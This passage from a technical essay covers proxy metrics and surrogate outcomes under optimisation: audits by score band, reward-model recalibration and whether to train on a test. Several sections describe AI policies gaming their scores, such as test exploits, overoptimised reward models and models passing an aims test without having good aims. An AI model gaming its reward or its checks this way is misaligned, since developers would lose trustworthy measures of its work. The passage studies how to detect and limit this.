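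The known exceptions often involve content quality. Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from its ranking system for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

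Companies tend to stop experiments early if the effects are very large in either direction, so there is little evidence about the long-term effects of changes with extreme short-term results. An agent that optimises a short-term metric hard would tend to produce such results.

Workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only among experiments of the same class. An index learned from notification experiments, for example, could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. Prentice made the same point about medicine, where blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. Evidence that a surrogate failed can also be applied too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied CAST's findings to patients with heart conditions that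 the trial hadn't studied.

A surrogate can fail even within one class of experiments if people start designing treatments to raise it. One workshop participant described a company that finds a correlation between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days. More users are then active on day 7, but that activity no longer reflects the interest that used to bring users back on day 60.

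Most of the treatments in these studies were attempts to cure a disease or improve a product, and few had been heavily optimised against the surrogate. A company that only picks the existing treatment with the best surrogate results is selecting by score, which preserves the relationship between surrogate and goal across those treatments.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is a partial exception, because it used a surrogate index to learn a rule for targeting customers and then compared the results with revenue over 18 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the rule performed about as well as one learned from the true long-term outcome, though the comparison had little statistical power. Directly optimising revenue from the first one to six months gave no detectable improvement over the existing policy. The choice of proxy therefore mattered, but learning one targeting rule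 is much milder optimisation than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

Netflix now uses a proxy metric in its routine decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company checked a new metric on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests it planned to run, and has since computed it for 257 tests. The past tests took place before the metric could influence what teams built, but once teams know that it affects launches, they have a reason to design for it.

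Recent statistical work tries to account for the possibility that the relationship between surrogate and outcome may differ in a new trial. Hsiao and colleagues start with an old trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. They generate many possible relationships for the new trial, each within a chosen distance of the old one, and calculate how often the treatment would be harmful. In the invented drug example above, the forecast gain is 8 points, so the drug would do harm if survival among treated patients were more than 8 points below the forecast at every surrogate value. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends this approach to several past trials.

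Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address a different uncertainty, which arises because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. They choose the surrogate transformation that performs best in the worst case consistent with the data and their modelling assumptions. When the data can't rule out that the surrogate is misleading, their estimate of its value shrinks towards zero. Applying the result to a new population requires assuming that patients with the same baseline characteristics would respond in the same way. Hsiao and colleagues drop that kind of assumption, but someone still has to decide how large a change is plausible, and data from the old trial can't determine that for a new kind of drug.

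## Checking and using a score after the policy has changed

After the policy changes, anyone who relies on the score has to decide whether the old labels, which record whether each outcome met the goal, still apply. They still apply if the new policy only selects among base outcomes by score. If the new policy was trained to raise the score, or can affect the measurement, someone has to label a sample of its own outcomes.

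### Reusing the old labels

For a policy that selects by score, a developer can collect the new scores, which takes no labelling, and weight the old goal rates by how often each score now occurs:

forecast = sum over m of P_0(G|m) × P_new(m)

HedgeTune relies on the same property. Because pooling can distort the result, the sum should be calculated separately for each prompt or other context. A developer with too few labels for that could group prompts by how often base answers pass, which also takes no labelling. In the earlier example, this would put the easy prompt (50% of answers pass) and the hard one (1%) in different groups.

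The forecast is less precise than the original check. In the running example, with all 1,000 base outcomes labelled, the base success rate of 17% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The forecast of 73.7% for the covariate-shift policy has a standard error of 3.6 points, because the forecast depends almost entirely on the 100 labelled passes. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of labels by dividing the actual number by 1 + chi-squared, which gives about 120 here. Labelling more high-scoring outcomes, which best-of-n can supply, would make the forecast more precise.

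Developers can sometimes still use old labels after training has changed the mix of outputs at each score. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) weights each old outcome by the probability ratio w(x), which developers of a language model can compute. For the harmful policy in the running example, w is 1 for good passes, 41.5 for false passes and 0.1 for fails. The weighted average of the old outcomes gives the correct success rate of 8.9%.

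But 83% of the weight now falls on 20 false passes. If the base batch had contained none, the forecast would have been badly wrong. The problem grows quickly as the new policy moves further from the base policy. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical outcome of the new policy is about 22,000 times more likely than under the base policy, so a base batch of ordinary size will contain hardly any like it.

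Prinster and colleagues therefore cap w, much as a quantilizer does, and use labels from a policy known to be safe to choose the cap. They start from the safest cap, loosen it only while every cap so far meets the limit on harm, and add a margin for sampling error. Estimating the harm under every cap and picking the loosest one that looks safe would tend to select a cap whose harm was underestimated by chance. Suppose twenty candidate policies each cause harm 10% of the time, and a developer estimates each rate from a separate batch of 100 labelled outcomes. The lowest of the twenty estimates will average about 5%. In the paper's experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate caps could also improve the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

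Their guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change. It wouldn't cover a lender whose applicants respond to a new approval rule, for example.

### Auditing the new policy's own outcomes

If the old labels may no longer apply, the direct approach is to sort the new policy's outcomes into score bands, pick some at random from each band and label them. To estimate a goal rate of 80% to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes

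1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 61

labels, or about 60. The table shows what an auditor could expect from 60 labelled passes under each policy in the running example. The last two columns split the change from the base success rate of 17%, in percentage points.

| Policy | Good outcomes among 60 passes | Forecast from old labels | Actual success rate | Change from score frequencies | Change from the scores' meaning |
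|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: covariate shift | 48 | 73.7% | 73.7% | +56.7 | 0 |
| Second: harmful concept shift | 5 | 73.7% | 8.9% | +56.7 | −64.8 |
| Third: beneficial concept shift | 59 | 73.7% | 89.9% | +56.7 | +16.2 |

The three policies have identical scores, but 60 labels are enough to tell them apart. Ten would usually be enough to detect the harmful policy. Among ten labelled passes, it would produce three or fewer good ones about 99% of the time, while a policy with an 80% goal rate would do so less than once in 1,000 audits. Smaller changes take more labels to detect, with about 290 from each policy needed to distinguish 80% from 70% (see the section on experiments).

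The split in the last two columns follows *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which first changes how often each case occurs and then changes the relationship. The paper also tests for subgroups in which performance has dropped sharply, because an acceptable average can hide them.

This split needs a goal rate from the old data at every score that occurs in the new data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the old and new relationships only over cases that are common under both distributions. The method works for any summary of an outcome, including a score, and puts the effect of rare or unseen cases in a separate term. The three terms call for different responses. If familiar but difficult cases have become more common, reweighting the old data may be enough. If the relationship has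 changed, the fix may require new labels or more information about each case. If the problem comes from cases that the old data barely covered, those cases need labels.

The size of each term depends on which scores it is averaged over. For the harmful policy, the method of Cai and colleagues gives a concept-shift term of −37 points instead of −65, because their shared distribution has roughly equal numbers of passes and fails. The sign is the same, and the goal rate in each band doesn't depend on this choice.

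*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors start with a simple design: label items from each score band in proportion to the band's size, average the labels within each band, and weight those averages by band size. The paper compared methods on data that people had already labelled in full, revealing only the labels that each method selected. Ignoring the scores when choosing what to label raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62% on human preference data and more than doubled it for most of 19 question-answering systems.

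More elaborate designs helped less reliably. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines a few human labels with many automatic scores to get confidence intervals that are valid no matter how biased the scores are. But after Liu and colleagues used the scores to form ten bands, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

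Giving fewer labels to bands where the judge seems confident can make the overall estimate less accurate. In one question-answering system, the top band had scores close to 1, but people approved only 77% of its answers. A rule based on the judge's confidence cut that band from 25 labels to five, and the error of the overall estimate rose by 72%. This is especially a risk after optimisation, when most outcomes may be in the top band.

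Using too many bands can also make an estimate less accurate. When Liu and colleagues estimated an overall average from 100 labels, using ten bands in each of four task groups left most bands with only two labels, and five bands per group gave a more accurate result. But an auditor checking whether a particular score has changed its meaning needs enough labels in that score's band alone, so five bands with 60 labels each would take 300 labels.

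*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring robot behaviour, instead proposes a single ratio, the gain on a panel of judges not used in training divided by the gain on the training score. A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole gain. If we replace the panel with the true goal, the ratio in the running example is −0.10 for the harmful policy and 0.90 for the beneficial one. It is only 0.70 for the covariate-shift policy, so a ratio below 1 is not evidence of concept shift. The survey also recommends reporting two measures that bear more directly on concept shift: the gap between score and success rate in each band, and the judge's error on outcomes from the start and end of training.

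### What a threshold promises

People often use a score to decide when to stop, such as by accepting the first program that scores at least 0.9. Suppose an agent draws outcomes from the base policy until one scores at least t. This is rejection sampling, so the accepted outcome meets the goal with probability P_0(G|M ≥ t), regardless of how many draws it took.

This can be much safer than looking for the highest score. In the earlier example of a test whose rare perfect scores are mostly exploits, an agent that accepts the first pass of either kind succeeds 79% of the time. Best-of-5,000 succeeds only 5.5% of the time, because it keeps searching after it has found an ordinary pass.

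The guarantee is about the average over all scores above t, so an outcome that barely reaches t may be less likely to meet the goal. It also applies to each context separately. In the example with easy and hard prompts, 94% of the pooled base passes were good. If the agent keeps trying until it has one pass on every prompt, half of its passes come from hard prompts, and only 57.5% are good (the average of 95% for easy prompts and 20% for hard ones).

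Other kinds of covariate shift can break the promise even when every score keeps its meaning. Nearly all outcomes from best-of-5,000 clear the passing threshold t, but most now have perfect scores, which were already a bad sign before the policy changed. "At least t" is less specific than an exact score, so its meaning can change when the mix of scores above t changes. A developer can detect this by reweighting old labels if enough of them are for high-scoring outcomes.

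Under concept shift, the old labels do not guarantee anything about outcomes above the threshold, even when scores are modest. In the training run by Reddy M and Karmakar with a frozen reward model, the final programs scored about 0.6 on average and had almost no true reward. Stopping at an ordinary score avoids selecting rare extremes, but a trained policy may reach the same score with a different mix of outcomes. The threshold therefore needs rechecking on outcomes from the policy that will be in use.

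In a few settings, one can adjust the threshold instead. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) concerns controllers that must keep a physical system safe while steering it to a target. Suppose an error measure stays below q in 95% of runs under the old policy, and changing the policy can raise it by at most ρ from any starting point. The error then stays below q + ρ in at least 95% of runs under the new policy. The method requires a known ρ, and it's hard to see how to obtain one for a language model trained on a reward model's scores.

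A score in continuous use also needs regular checks. *WATCH* (2025) describes a test that runs as outcomes arrive and can detect concept shift, or covariate shift too extreme to have been anticipated, even when the time of the change is unknown. Since either kind of shift can trigger the alarm, a developer would still need an audit by score band to find out which had occurred.

### Recalibrating during training

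Developers can label some of the policy's outcomes during training and use those labels to correct the score. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, with a 27-billion-parameter model that learned to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Testing each proposal requires training a model, and they estimate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical run would cost more than $16 million.

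They therefore gave a second language model the records of 100 real experiments, had it predict how much each proposal would help, and used its predictions as the reward. Three times during 96 training steps, they tested some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals, running 100 further experiments in total, and added the results to the records. For comparison, they trained another policy without updating the records.

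They then extended both runs to 128 steps, with a fourth update for the recalibrated one, and tested proposals for tasks held out of training. With fixed records, the predictor ranked 72% of proposal pairs correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With updated records, it still ranked 61% correctly at step 128. At step 96, predicted and real rewards differed by about 2.0 with fixed records and about 0.85 with updated ones.

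The two policies had diverged by then, so Lin and colleagues also scored the same proposals with both sets of records. On the recalibrated policy's proposals at step 96, accuracy was 46% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones, so the updates themselves made the difference. It is less certain what they corrected. The policy may have changed the mix of proposals behind each prediction, or the highest-rated proposals may have been overrated from the start and only become more common.

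A correction can also take time to work. In one family of models, the original predictor gave a reward of about +0.8 to a change in the amount of text processed per training update, when the real value was about −1.5. The first recalibration, after step 16, tested seven proposals with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then rated the change at −1.7, but the change's share of proposals for that family kept rising until step 24, when it reached 45%. It fell to 8% by step 64.

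Testing randomly chosen proposals gave worse results than testing the highest-rated ones. The average real gain on one group of held-out tasks was 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text) with random choices and 17.1 with the highest-rated proposals. The random sample at the first recalibration did not include the overrated change, and its share peaked at 80%. Random testing also added a misleading record of a change that happened to work on one task. The policy then proposed that change widely for related tasks, where it did harm on average.

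Labels on the highest-rated outcomes are useful for correcting the score where training is about to push hardest, but they can't be used to estimate the policy's overall success rate. These outcomes will also tend to fall short of their predictions because of the regressional effect described earlier. A developer who wants both a better score and a fair estimate of the goal rate needs labels on some of the highest-rated outcomes and on a representative sample of all the policy's outcomes.

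Each recalibration also changes the score, as refitting a verifier does, so earlier checks no longer apply. Wan and colleagues point out that the next round of training changes the data again, so an earlier correction can stop being valid.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation across four rounds of training. In each round, they sampled answers from the latest policy, had a larger reward model label them in place of people, retrained the proxy reward model and optimised the policy again. The gap between proxy and true reward tended to shrink over the rounds, and keeping the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Restarting each round from the original policy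 was more robust, since policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

Other methods update the reward model without any new labels:

- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, divide the policy's answers into those that score above and below the level the reward model expects for the prompt, then train the reward model to separate them further. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%.
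- Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's internal states and train it to prefer the answers it already scores highest. Win rates on a chat benchmark rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points.

Both methods are improvements, but neither can replace an audit. If the reward model overrates a new kind of answer, an update that uses the model's own scores may reinforce the error. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark also can't show what a score means for the answers the policy now produces.

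Some scores need little correction. In the mathematics training by Agnihotri and Kapoor, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate for all 100 steps without recalibration. A steady average could hide opposite changes at high and low scores, but large ones are unlikely here because calibration error was low across score bands. Agnihotri and Kapoor could measure this only because they had the correct answer to every problem.

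### Training on a test or holding it back

A developer with a good but imperfect test can train models to pass it, or use it only to decide which finished models to keep. The choice matters most for properties that are hard to check directly, such as whether a model has the aims its developers intended.

The argument for holding the test back starts with training methods that produce a good model 10% of the time and a test that passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If developers train models independently and keep the first one that passes, it has a 50% chance of being good, by the same calculation as for the judge in the section on changing the relationship. P(G|pass) stays the same because the developers are selecting by score.

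If they train on the test instead, a pass may mean much less. If a small adjustment can make a bad model pass without making it good, training might make only that adjustment. Every model would then pass, but still only 10% would be good. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but the 10% figure is a guess about how training would behave.

However, training on a test can also produce more good models. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, training on the test is better if it raises the prior odds that a model is good by a larger factor than it lowers the test's likelihood ratio. If the test is held back, the odds that a model that passes is good are 1/9 × 9, or 1 to 1. If training cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3, training breaks even when 25% of the trained models are good. If it makes the test useless, with a ratio of 1, it breaks even at 50%.

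Experiments have shown both effects. Hou's mathematics checker, with 10% of its verdicts reversed, had exactly the error rates in this argument. Training on it more than doubled the share of correct answers and left the likelihood ratio at 9, though this case was favourable because the errors were random. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, the share of correct answers hardly changed, while the likelihood ratio of human approval fell close to 1.

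The number of models that developers can train also matters. In the original example only 18% of models pass, so finding one takes 5.6 attempts on average. Suppose the developers can train only three models and will use the last if none passes. They have a 45% chance of finding one that passes, and about a 23% chance of ending up with a good one. Training on the test would then be the better choice if it raised the share of good models above 23%, even if every model passed. If the developers can train only one model and will use it regardless, the test result makes no difference and only the share of good models matters.

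The 50% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, and models from similar methods may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the developers' methods work and a 90% chance that none does. If they keep training until a model passes, they will eventually get a pass either way, and the chance that the model is good is back to 10%. A long run of failures should make them doubt the methods, and a pass at the end of it is weak evidence that the model is good. It may be better to use early failures to decide which methods to drop, although letting test results guide the search makes it less like pure selection.

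Holding back a test can't make up for having very few good candidates. If 1% of models are good and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

To settle the question in a particular case, developers would need to know the share of good models and the test's likelihood ratio, both with and without training on the test. They would also need to know how many attempts they can afford and how correlated the failures of those attempts are. Estimating the first two requires an independent check of the goal on models trained each way, which may be feasible for small models but very costly for large ones.

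Developers with two tests can train on one and hold back the other. Suppose training on the first test raises the share of good models from 10% to 25%, while the second keeps its likelihood ratio of 9. A model that passes the second test then has a 75% chance of being good. This works only if the tests make different mistakes, because otherwise training on one could weaken both.
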